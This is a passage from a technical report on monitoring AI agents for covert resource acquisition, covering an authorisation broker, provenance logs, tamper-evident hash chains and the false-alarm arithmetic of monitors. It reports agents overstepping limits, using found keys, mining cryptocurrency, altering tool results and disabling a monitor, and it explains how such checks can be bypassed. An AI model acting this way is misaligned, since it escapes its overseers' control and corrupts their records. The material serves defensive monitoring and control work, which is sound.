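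1. The agent proposes the acquisition. The broker checks it against the envelope and issues a permit for this one request.
2. The broker reserves the money or quota that the machine will use up.
3. The broker saves the request and dispatches it to the provider with a unique key, so that a retry after a crash counts as the same request.
4. When the provider returns the machine, the broker puts it in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
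5. The broker asks the provider what the machine can actually do, including its role, its network access and whether it can create further resources. Zhu and Wang call this resolving the resource.
6. The broker compares those powers with the envelope, taking into account everything the agent already holds. If they fit, it activates the machine and gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.

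The permit from the first step covers ordering the machine and receiving it, but not using it. Each later use that the envelope governs needs its own single-use permit, and the broker rechecks that the envelope is valid and the machine unchanged. If the responsible engineer withdraws the authorisation, the handle stops working at the next use. The agent never sees the underlying credential, so it can't copy it into a file or pass it to another agent.

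The sixth step considers the agent's resources together because some that are harmless alone become dangerous in combination. An envelope can allow an agent either to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both. Separate lists of permitted data and permitted destinations can't express this rule, because an agent with both powers would satisfy each list. Zhu and Wang also require that removing a resource or narrowing its powers never turns a permitted set into a forbidden one. A security team can therefore always revoke access without violating the envelope, although the agent may then be unable to finish its task.

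### Equal records, different powers

Suppose the envelope allows the agent to spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The agent orders exactly that. The payment is valid, the price is right, the agent was entitled to call the service, and the provider confirms delivery. But the machine arrives with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks. Every check on the purchase passes, yet the machine would give the agent powers nobody meant it to have. The broker's design keeps the machine in quarantine because its actual powers exceed the envelope.

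Zhu and Wang's proof about monitors that see only the transaction relies on this kind of delivery. Let *z* stand for the caller, the service, the amount, the scope of the permission, the order, the declared item and the receipt. If a rule based on *z* allows the delivery, it lets in the administrator machine. If it refuses, it also blocks any read-only machine that has the same *z*, even though the envelope permits that machine. So no such rule can be both safe and free of wrongful refusals, and although a rule that refuses everything would be safe, no agent could work under it.

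The monitor can inspect what the agent has received, as the broker does, or the company can limit in advance what the agent can receive. A narrow PassRole permission, for example, limits which roles the agent can attach to a machine. If the agent can attach only one role, and that role is read-only, the machine can't gain administrator access through its role. A company with strict rules of this kind may not need to quarantine ordinary machines, provided that it also controls their network access and prevents later changes to the role.

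A budget alone isn't enough, because the four free workers in Zhu and Wang's earlier example would pass any budget even though the task allowed only one. The broker traces the workers' aliases to their controller, activates the first worker and leaves the other three in quarantine. The agent can't get around the limits by asking for a second grant, because grants from the same issuer to the same controller under the same version of the policy share one set of limits.

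In the refund example, an ordinary budget would allow another purchase once the money is back, leaving the agent with two working credentials. Zhu and Wang record payment, delivery and the right to use a resource separately, so the refund changes only the payment entry. The first credential counts against the limit until the broker has cut it off or the provider has confirmed that nobody can use it any more. The agent's statement that it has deleted the credential does not remove it from the count.

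### What the prepared traces show

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 scripted sequences of events, called traces. The traces cover five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. Each kind has four benign traces and eight unsafe ones. The unsafe traces include cases where a resource arrives with more power than the agent ordered, or where a retry produces two resources instead of one. The system accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

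It stopped 25 of the unsafe traces at activation, five at delivery and ten at the moment of use. In those last ten, the policy or the details of the intended use changed after the broker had prepared a permit. A broker that checked resources only on arrival would have let them through.

For comparison, Zhu and Wang ran six simpler checks that used only information such as the price, the permission's scope or the fields of the request. Each accepted all 60 traces, including the 40 unsafe ones, because the traces were built to satisfy those checks. The result illustrates the proof, and Zhu and Wang say it is not a failure rate for real payment or permission systems.

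The perfect score mainly shows that the program does what its design requires, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the cases. They also wrote a second program that checked the records without using the first one's decision code. Its results matched the first program's on all 60 traces, and it rejected all 89 records that they had tampered with. This check makes a simple programming error less likely, but it can't reveal an unsafe acquisition that nobody thought to include.

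Another test used Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. The broker created each container without starting it, inspected it, and started it only with a valid permit. Both benign cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised start. No AI model chose the actions, and no cloud provider was involved. The design has not been tested against an agent that tries one route after another.

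Zhu and Wang also examined 32 units of public documentation to see whether existing systems already supply the evidence needed for activation. The units came from the RepliBench tests and from four protocols, which cover payments, online commerce, communication between agents and connections to tools. None of the units supplied all 39 necessary fields. In 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations of unit and field, the field was unavailable from that unit.

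The audit does show that a company can't get an activation check just by adopting one of these protocols. But the protocols serve other purposes, and a set of tests for replication wouldn't be expected to supply authorisation data. The sample also leaves out the interfaces through which AWS and Google Cloud report a machine's role and settings, which is where a broker would look first. A well-run cloud account could be missing much less evidence.

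### Acquisitions that bypass the broker

Zhu and Wang prove, under eleven assumptions, that no resource can become usable outside its envelope. The most demanding assumption is complete mediation, which means that every acquisition, and every later use that the envelope governs, must pass through the broker. Their tested setup excludes general command shells, direct network access and tool servers not registered with the broker.

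Coding agents commonly work in a shell. If the build agent finds a credential, it can call the cloud provider from the shell without sending the broker a proposal. Several of the reported cases also involved routes that a broker would not have covered, such as keys left exposed online, GPUs that ROME already had, and a server that the Medicare agent entered without a credential.

To make the assumption true, a company has to block the other routes, so the NCSC's network levels matter here too. An agent that can reach only the broker and a few approved services has far fewer ways around the broker. The approved services need the same scrutiny, though, since OpenAI's agents reached other systems through their package store.

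The broker also becomes a target, because it keeps the credentials that the agents must not see. Zhu and Wang assume that nobody can break into it, but the NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in their own controls. In July, OpenAI's agents got into a cloud store of credentials. A broker should run under a separate identity, on machines that the agents can't administer.

Some of the other assumptions are also hard to meet with ordinary services. The broker has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same controller, but an outside service may not provide that information. It also has to tie the final permission check to the action so that nothing can change between them, which many services don't support. Even in the Docker test, the broker's records were separate from Docker's state, so a crash after one was updated but before the other could leave them inconsistent.

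A broker that covers only some routes can still help a monitor, because it produces a list of every resource it has activated. The security team can compare this list with the provider's inventory of machines, keys and accounts. A machine in the inventory but not on the list came by another route, and the team should find out which. The comparison covers only the company's own cloud accounts, so it would miss an account the agent opened elsewhere.

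Even a complete broker may approve the surplus machine. If the build agent has shut down its first machine and the envelope is still open, a second machine of the same kind fits every limit. The broker can check that the request gives a permitted purpose, but not that the agent will use the machine for it. Closing the envelope when the build ends would prevent this. For open-ended work such as research or maintenance, nobody can say in advance when the need for machines will end, so a monitor that can see what the agent is doing must decide whether another machine is needed.

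### Delay and blocked work

The checks are fast. On a laptop-class processor, Zhu and Wang measured a median of about 2 milliseconds for a complete trace, and 99 per cent of traces took less than 4. Preparing and redeeming the permit for a single use took a little over half a millisecond. These times leave out saving records to disk, network traffic and the provider's work. A real broker would have to query the provider at least twice for each resource, once to find out what the resource can do and again just before activation. Those queries are tolerable when a machine will run for an hour, but they would be a nuisance when an agent creates hundreds of short-lived machines.

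Wrongful refusals are likely to be a bigger problem than delay. The broker refuses any type of resource it doesn't recognise, and keeps a resource in quarantine if the provider's answer is missing or ambiguous. The company may have to pay for a quarantined machine while the agent waits for it. All 20 benign traces succeeded, but that is weak evidence that wrongful refusals are rare. Even if the traces had been a random sample of real requests, the result would be consistent with a wrongful refusal rate of almost 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. They were not, so the true rate could be higher still.

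Somebody also has to write the envelopes and maintain a connection to each provider. If the envelopes are too tight, engineers will spend much of their time approving exceptions, and they may then widen the envelopes until they exclude little. It seems sensible to reserve full quarantine for credentials, accounts, child agents and machines with powerful roles. For plain machines with no role, narrow permissions and a limit on how many an agent may hold may be enough.

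An agent that can't get what it needs may look for it elsewhere, as OpenAI's model did when it used the crypto wallet. If the broker wrongly refuses a request, the agent could likewise try a key it has found, which is harder to detect than the original request. The broker should notify the responsible person of each refusal and give the agent a way to ask for more, and the monitor should watch what the agent does next.

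## Logging which task led to which resource

An authorisation record lists what an agent may hold, and a cloud provider's inventory lists what exists. A provenance log connects the two by recording what caused what, so an investigator can trace a new machine or key back to the process, agent, task and person behind it.

### From single events to a graph

The company first collects events from the agent platform, the machines on which agents run and the cloud provider. Each event needs a time, an actor, an action and an identifier that also appears in the other logs. Software then links each event to the earlier ones that made it possible, producing a provenance graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. When a new resource appears, the monitor follows the arrows backwards until it reaches an approved task or there are no earlier events to follow.

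Suppose the build agent's afternoon leaves these records, along with one from months before:

| Event | Time | What happened | Direct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | Another team's setup script writes a cloud key into a configuration file | None on record |
| 2 | 14:00 | An engineer opens the build task, which allows one machine | The engineer |
| 3 | 14:01 | The agent platform starts a session and issues it a short-lived credential | Event 2 |
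| 4 | 14:02 | The session starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands | Event 3 |
| 5 | 14:20 | The shell calls the cloud provider with the session's credential and gets machine A | Events 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 14:31 | The shell starts a search script | Event 4 |
| 7 | 14:32 | The script reads the configuration file and finds the key | Events 1 and 6 |
| 8 | 14:33 | The script calls the cloud provider with the key and gets machine B | Event 7 |

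Machine A can be traced without a break through the shell and the session to the build task and the engineer. Machine B's path splits where the script read the key. One branch runs through the script, the shell and the session to the same build task, so the security team can see which agent to stop and whom to ask. The other branch follows the key to the configuration file and the setup script, and ends there because nobody recorded a task that required the key.

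A simple rule would catch this by requiring every branch behind a new resource to end at the approved task that the session is working on. Requiring the session's own task, rather than any approved task, covers the case of a key that another team still uses for its own approved work. In a company with many old keys of unknown origin, the rule would raise a lot of false alarms until somebody registered or replaced the keys.

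The rule does not catch the surplus machine because its path to the engineer is complete. However, the graph places the successful build just before the new machine, which is evidence that the task no longer needed one.

Event 8 is also harder to link than it appears in the table, because the script runs on the agent's machine while the provider logs the call. Matching the two depends on the time and network address, and if twenty agents share one outgoing address, the call may match several of them. Giving each agent a separate address makes the match much more reliable.

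### Following causes inside a machine

Links between processes and files come from the operating system's kernel, the core program that other programs must ask whenever they open a file, start a process or use the network. On Linux, a technique called eBPF lets a monitor run small programs inside the kernel that note these requests as they happen. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use it to mark an agent's process and pass the mark on by four rules:

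- A marked process passes its mark to any process it starts.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file receives the mark.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it receives the mark.

The rule about reading matters because an agent can write a script that an unrelated program runs hours later. The rule about endings is deliberately broad. It tracks helper processes that live for only a few milliseconds, but it also marks parents that may have received nothing from them. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the monitoring slowed the work by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

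These marks spread forwards from the agent, so they would show that the search script belongs to the build agent, but not how the key got into the file in March. To find that out, the company also needs records of the other team's work.

### Attack graphs and dependency explosion

Security researchers were building such graphs years before companies had AI agents to monitor. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis et al., 2026) describes several early systems. SLEUTH (2017) passed tags between processes and files to reconstruct an attack. HOLMES (2019) correlated suspicious information flows to find long campaigns by skilled intruders. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) proposed using records of the whole system to detect attacks regardless of how the intruder got in.

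Passing tags along leads to a problem researchers call dependency explosion. A process that runs for weeks reads from many sources and writes to many files, and each write carries the tags of everything the process has read so far. Eventually, nearly every file seems to depend on every task, so tracing a new key back leads to hundreds of tasks, only one of which matters.

All the agents used OpenAI's package store, so simple tagging would have linked any agent that downloaded a file from it to every agent that had ever uploaded one. Some of those links were real, because the agents left each other notes there. Removing every link through the store would have made the graph readable, but it would also have hidden that communication.

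Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, try to limit the problem without losing such links. Their system assigns a separate label to each independent instruction the model receives. If a session has picked up an older label from a file, the next instruction starts a new chain and stores a cross-reference to the old one. An investigator can follow the cross-reference, but the two chains don't merge. Users can also let labels expire and exclude known noisy files. Expiry is risky for detecting covert acquisition, because a key can sit unused for months. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels link unrelated events or miss real links.

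Another remedy keeps the full graph and ranks the alerts. NoDoze, from 2019, scores each alert by how rare the events leading to it are, so an alert with a common history ranks lower. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that this kind of triage removed 84 to 97 per cent of false alerts on test networks of tens to hundreds of machines, but took tens of seconds or more per alert, too slow for a commercial product that monitors many companies. That speed may be acceptable for monitoring agents if the monitor traces the graph only when an agent gains a machine, key or account. At 30 seconds each, one worker process could check 2,880 of these events a day.

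*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) points out that ranking by rarity can miss intruders who use legitimate system commands, because they leave a history of common events. An agent that calls the cloud with a found key and the usual tools would leave the same kind of history.

UNICORN, from 2020, compresses a long-running graph into short summaries and looks for unusual ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, gives it an F1 score of 0.85 on staged attacks. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. According to the survey, UNICORN also uses a lot of memory, and nobody has adequately evaluated its false alarms at scale.

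### Detectors that learn what is normal

Most recent detectors learn from a period of harmless activity and flag anything that differs from it. Their published scores are often excellent. For example, ThreaTrace, from 2022, has an F1 of 0.978 in the same survey. Three re-evaluations from 2026 report much worse results.

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) inspected the released code of nine detectors and ran four of them. On one dataset, ThreaTrace's own scoring gives it a precision of 93.8 per cent. That scoring counts attack-related points up to two links from an alarm as detected, and ignores false alarms within two links of the attack. Only seven of the 994 alarms ThreaTrace raised were on points that its own list assigns to the attack, a precision of 0.7 per cent. An alarm near an attack may still help an investigator, but in a busy graph harmless points are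 often near an attack too.

Moon and colleagues also found that the code of four detectors (Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and MAGIC) used the attack labels in the test data to select a model or an alarm threshold. A defender does not have these labels in advance. When they selected Orthrus and Velox models without the labels, the average scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale. On one dataset, Velox's average score fell from 0.755 to 0.423.

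A common way to set the threshold is to use the highest score of any point in a harmless trial period. If the trial contained *N* points and later activity resembles it, a new harmless point exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(*N* + 1). Among *M* new harmless points, the detector will raise about *M*/(*N* + 1) false alarms. For example, a trial of 10,000 points leads to about 100 false alarms among a million new harmless points. The number of points in the trial therefore determines the false alarm rate. When Moon and colleagues reduced the trial data in one experiment, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

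Guerra and colleagues compared learned detectors with a simple list of the program names and file locations seen in training, raising an alarm for anything not on the list. They used four recordings of a staged attack exercise by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The list had the best F1 on all four, but the scores were low, from 0.006 to 0.273. Velox, one of the learned detectors, reached 88 per cent precision on one dataset but found well under 1 per cent of the attack processes.

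Learning did help on the dataset with the most complete descriptions of processes and files. There, Guerra and colleagues' own model reached an F1 of 0.62 after they lowered its threshold, with fewer false alarms than the list. They chose that threshold by trying several on the test data, so a defender using the model might have scored lower. The result still suggests that a company should record full command lines and file paths before it pays for a more advanced detector.

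The test closest to covert resource acquisition comes from *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used records from customers of two commercial security services. One case was a real attack that hijacked more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. The intruders got in through weak database passwords, disguised their program as a normal database command and scheduled it to run repeatedly. The researchers trained five detectors on four days of records from one of the servers, then tested them on the first day of the attack.

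| Detector | Share of attack points detected | Share of harmless points flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NodLink | 86.2% | 18.5% |
| MAGIC | 39.5% | 51.4% |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 52.4% |
| Flash | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

NodLink did well because the attackers had encoded their commands in a way that was very unusual on that server. An agent typing ordinary commands would leave it less evidence. Even with the unusual commands, NodLink raised 39,830 false alarms on one machine in a day, many of them repeats. When Xiao and colleagues grouped the flagged points by the program or file behind them, they had 112 real items and 321 false ones, few enough for an analyst to read.

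A cautious detector is also more useful than its detection rate suggests, because a few correct alarms can expose a whole attack. Orthrus raised 18 alarms on average, and half were correct. But in another count on the same attack, it raised six alarms, all false.

Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23 per cent of harmless points when no attack was under way on a computer whose harmless activity changed every day. Grouping similar processes cut NodLink's false alarm rate on that computer from about 25 to 10 per cent. Coding agents constantly write and run new scripts, so their machines probably resemble this computer more than a steady database server.

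The graphs also take a lot of storage and memory. The attacked cloud server produced about 226,000 harmless points in one day, so a thousand similar servers would add more than 200 million a day. Guerra and colleagues' model could run with 80 GB of memory, and they allocated up to 128 GB to some of the other models.

None of these evaluations measured covert acquisitions by an AI agent, so they are a poor guide to how often a detector would catch one. They also give good reason to distrust a vendor's single headline score. The rule that every branch must end at an approved task avoids some of their problems because it checks for a missing link rather than learning what is normal, but it depends on complete records.

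### What tool, system and cloud logs each leave out

For agents, complete records have to come from several places. Here is what three kinds of log would contain about the build agent's afternoon:

| What happened | Tool-call log | System log on the agent's machine | Cloud control-plane log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer gives the task | The instruction | Nothing readable | Nothing |
| The search script starts | The command that launched it | The new process and its parent | Nothing |
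| The script reads the key | Only what the script prints | The process and the file | Nothing |
| The script calls the provider | Only what the script prints | A connection to the provider's address | The operation and the key's owner |
| Machine B starts | Only what the script prints | Nothing | The machine and its settings |

A tool-call log is easy to keep, because agent software usually sends all tool calls through one place. It is weakest for shell commands, because a single recorded call can set off any number of actions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying users from a deposit when the log proves that an agent broke a promise, and examines what such a log can prove. It discusses ROME, the Alibaba model that opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency. If ROME had used a tool that records the destination,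 checking the log against a list of permitted destinations could have exposed the connection. The log would not have shown a connection opened inside a shell command, nor the use of the GPUs.

System logs contain the connection but not the instruction that led to it, so an agent writing a data-analysis script can look the same as one writing a malicious program. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) present a monitor that reads the agent's exchanges with its model, before encryption and after decryption, and records what the agent's processes do. It matches the exchanges to the process activity by process ancestry, closeness in time (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and shared text such as a file name.

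In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page got a coding agent to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. The monitoring tool AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model analysed the merged events and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 per cent across three coding tasks.

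AgentSight follows only the agent's own process and its descendants, so it can miss actions that the agent schedules for later. Bao and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that, at an attacker's request, installed a script to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler, which is not a descendant of the agent, later ran the script and opened a connection that gave the attacker control. Bao and colleagues' system traced this connection back to the original request. It had stored a label on the script when the agent wrote it, the scheduler picked up the label when it opened the file, and the connection inherited the label. This tracking slowed three coding tasks by 4.5 to 8 per cent.

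The labels exist in the kernel of one machine, so they don't carry over to a new machine in the cloud. To keep tracing the session, the company can tag each new machine with the session's number at creation and install a recorder before the agent can use it. The broker in Zhu and Wang's design would be a good place to do both, since an agent that writes its own tags could name any task.

Approvals should be logged as carefully as actions. Many agents record a user's permission only as a sentence in a conversation, which a program can't reliably match to a call. Hua and colleagues tested their rule checks on three sets of agent tasks and detected violations in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained any. When they changed the agent software in two of the sets to save permissions and similar facts as structured data, the figure rose to 79.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 6.7 to 7.4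 per cent of clean runs. Those tasks mostly involved payments, messages and customer service, but the same approach applies to acquiring resources. If the engineer approves a second machine in a chat message, the provenance log should contain an entry that links the approval to that machine.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the log can give a stolen key an approved origin. Hua and colleagues guard against this with a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely if the data change at all. If *T*ₙ is the *n*th record and *H* the function that makes fingerprints, then

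*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*T*ₙ)),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Each fingerprint depends on all the records before it. Someone who alters record 40 changes fingerprint 40 and every later one, and anybody outside who has kept a later fingerprint can detect it.

A chain alone doesn't reveal a call that nobody recorded. The system therefore signs an announcement before each tool call and waits until the user's software has stored it. If the call runs and its record goes missing, the announcement remains. The whole process takes less than 80 milliseconds per tool call. In one agent program, it added 49 milliseconds to calls that took 3.8 seconds on average.

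A record can be false even if nobody has changed it since it was written. Hua and colleagues cite METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found agents altering what their tool calls returned in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. A hash chain would preserve the altered result, but an investigator can compare it with a system log of the same moment that the agent can't write to.

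*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system designed to protect the log even from the cloud provider. Omega runs agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. Agents have the lowest of three privilege levels and no direct access to disks or networks. When an agent tries to use a tool or contact another agent, a more privileged program checks the request against a policy and adds an entry to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. To detect if somebody replaces stored records with an older copy, Omega uses a counter that only goes up.

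The user also needs to know that the program writing the log is the real one. Omega uses hardware attestation for this. The processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the first software it loaded, that software takes a fingerprint of what loads next, and the user compares the fingerprints with the expected values.

On average, each step of an agent's work took 7 per cent longer on Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than in containers, which are lighter and less isolated. These figures cover the whole platform, including encrypted work on the GPU, and don't show how much time the logging adds. The prototype that Bodea and colleagues measured also lacked the separation between privilege levels and the checks at start-up, both of which keep an agent away from the log. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03 per cent, which is plausible.

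A company that doesn't need protection from its cloud provider can get much of the benefit more cheaply by immediately sending records to a separate account that no agent can administer. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent does not control the kernel, but an agent with full administrator rights on its machine might be able to switch the recorder off, so speed matters. An agent can also disable monitoring by accident, as OpenAI's agent did when it removed a monitor during routine work in October. An append-only log can't show what happened after its recorder stopped, so the recorder should send a regular signal, and a second system should raise an alarm when the signal ends.

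### Other organisations, retention and privacy

The graph usually stops at the edge of the company's own systems, as it did between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July. A company can add a session number to its agents' outgoing requests so that another organisation can report it back. This works for requests through approved channels, but an agent that connects from a shell with somebody else's key won't include the number.

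Work that an agent delegates to another agent can also go unrecorded. Hua and colleagues say their system cannot prove what agents without its recorder do, so the log would end at the message that delegated the task. This is a serious gap for detecting covert acquisition, because the second agent may itself be the acquired resource.

Hash chains help when organisations want to compare records. Hua and colleagues publish only hashes of the sessions and keep the sessions private until there is a dispute. The other side can then check that nobody has changed a session since its hash was published.

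How long to keep the records depends on how late people discover acquisitions. After a breach like the one at Medicare, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days might have nothing left to search. In the build example, the decisive record dates from March. It makes sense to keep the record of a resource's origin for at least as long as the resource exists, and for some months afterwards. These records can be small, since they need only identifiers, times and links. The full text of instructions and tool results takes more space and contains more private material, and the company can delete most of it sooner.

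That text can include customer data, employees' questions to the agent and the keys themselves. A log that contains working keys is an obvious target for an agent looking for one, so the recorder should save an identifier for each key and blank out the secret.

The graph includes employees' activity even if nobody set out to monitor them. Under Cui and colleagues' rules, an employee's text editor receives the agent's mark as soon as it opens a file that the agent wrote, and so does every file the employee then saves in that editor. On a shared laptop, the agent's log can gradually come to cover the person's working day as well. In the EU, records that identify employees fall under data protection law, which limits what an employer may collect and how long the employer may keep it. Running agents on separate machines avoids much of this and makes the graph smaller. Where people and agents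 must share a machine, the company can stop marks from spreading through programs that only people use, but it would then be unable to trace a key that an employee copies out of an agent's file.

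## How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Somebody has to check every acquisition a monitor flags, and most will be legitimate, because covert acquisitions are probably very rare. How many false alarms a team can handle depends on how long each check takes and whether the reviewers still expect to find anything.

### From detection rate to precision

Suppose a monitor judges *N* events a day. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate.

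Of the *N* events, *Nb* are covert acquisitions, and the monitor flags *Nbd* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are innocent, and it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. Precision, *p*, is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms. *N* cancels out, which leaves

*p* = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an acquisition (*d*) into the probability of an acquisition given an alarm (*p*). When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so precision depends on the ratio of *f* to *bd*. If they are equal, half the alarms are real, and if *f* is a hundred times larger, about one in a hundred is.

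People judging by intuition tend to leave the base rate out, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for computer security. The example is a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million audit records (log entries) a day. There are two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so *b* is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches 70 per cent of the intrusive records and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the others, then

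*p* = (0.00002 × 0.7) / (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.58.

About 58 per cent of the alarms are real. A detector that missed nothing would raise this only to about two thirds. If the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, even with a detector that missed nothing.

Axelsson also counted each group of ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day and, at the higher rate, 100 false alarms. One security officer might manage to check them all, but Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about the alarms because at most two would be real intrusions. No experiments on security staff existed then, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

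### One agent fleet, counted three ways

In this illustrative example, a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, with 100 calls in each. In one session, an agent covertly acquires resources. That session contains 20 suspect calls, such as searching for keys and testing what they open, and two of the 20 acquire something. Across all sessions, 5,000 calls a day acquire something, nearly all legitimately. The monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

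| What the monitor judges | Items a day | Bad items | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 10,000,000 | 20 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Every session | 100,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Acquisition calls only | 5,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |

The agents do the same things in all three rows. Precision changes because the company counts different items in each row, and covert acquisitions are a much larger share of acquisition calls than of all calls.

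The table uses equal rates to isolate this effect, but a real monitor's rates would differ. Suppose the monitor flags a session whenever it flags any call in that session. If each innocent call has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance that an innocent session of 100 calls is flagged is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent. The monitor would then flag about 9,500 innocent sessions a day instead of 100. To keep the false-alarm rate per session at 0.1 per cent, the rate per call would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

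Acquisition calls are probably harder to judge than calls in general. A detector can easily dismiss a call that reads a source file, but a legitimate request for a new machine looks much like a covert one. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, acquisition calls would produce 50 false alarms a day and precision would fall to 3.5 per cent. A monitor that checks only these calls also skips the other 18 suspect calls in the bad session, and it would have missed ROME's mining, which used GPUs the agent already had.

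Some monitors cannot reach a low false alarm rate at any useful threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor with a limited set of possible scores can give its highest score to some innocent sessions. If it does so for 0.5 per cent of them, every threshold that flags anything has a false alarm rate of at least 0.5 per cent, which is at least 500 false alarms a day in the example fleet.

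A low base rate also makes the absence of an alarm look more reassuring than it is. More than 99.99 per cent of the sessions that raise no alarm are innocent, but this would be true even without a monitor, because almost all sessions are innocent.

### From alarms to working hours

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check and an analyst can spend six hours a day checking, the monitor that judges every call creates about 1,670 hours of work a day, which requires 278 analysts. The monitor that judges sessions creates 17 hours of work, which requires about three analysts, and the one that judges acquisition calls creates a little over an hour.

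A team can also work out its maximum false alarm rate from the number of alarms its staff can check. One analyst can check 36 a day. Since nearly all alarms are false, the maximum rate is roughly 36 divided by the number of items monitored per day, which gives 3.6 in a million for calls, 0.036 per cent for sessions and 0.7 per cent for acquisition calls. At 0.7 per cent, the analyst would have time to check every acquisition alarm but might stop taking them seriously, because only about one in 20 would be real.

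If each check costs $15, the session monitor costs about $1,700 for each bad session it finds. That is cheap for catching an agent that has taken a key to the company's production servers, but expensive for catching one that has left a small machine running overnight. Monitoring every call would cost about $150,000 a day to find the same session.

Analysts make mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate security incidents, estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. If they reviewed the session monitor's alerts, they would still pass on 20 to 30 innocent sessions a day for further investigation, and the overall detection rate would fall from 90 per cent to between 77 and 81 per cent.

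Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre (the team that handles a company's security alarms) real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83 per cent of the alarms correctly but hardly ever gave a correct justification. This makes a monitor harder to tune, because someone who can't explain why an alarm was false can't easily write a rule to prevent similar ones.

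*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how a high share of false alarms affects the people who judge them. Its 51 participants, recruited around a university, each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other. The second group took 40 per cent longer, and the median precision of their decisions to escalate an alarm was 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the first group.

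Most of that fall in precision follows from Bayes' rule. The first group escalated roughly one in five false alarms. If the second group had done the same, its precision would still have been below 40 per cent because it saw many more false alarms. The groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they recognised. The extra time is the more interesting result, but participants worked for less than an hour and spent about 20 seconds on each alarm, and months of the same work could have quite different effects.

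Over a longer period, teams deal with false alarms by changing the rules. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Maintainers were no more likely to withdraw an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique.

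The obvious account to exclude from a rule about new machines is the build agent's, since it creates machines all day. Excluding it would stop most of the false alarms, but it would also permanently hide any surplus machine that account created. Too many false alarms can therefore lower the detection rate without anybody deciding to lower it. Giving each exclusion an expiry date would at least make somebody reconsider it.

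### What a second signal adds

A team can cut false alarms sharply by requiring two signals before it investigates. The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Each independent signal multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, which is 0.9/0.001, or 900, for the example monitor.

Before any alarm, the chance that a session is bad is 1 in 100,000. One signal raises it to about 0.9 per cent, and a second independent signal of the same quality raises it to 89 per cent. Requiring both signals cuts false alarms from 100 a day to about one every ten days.

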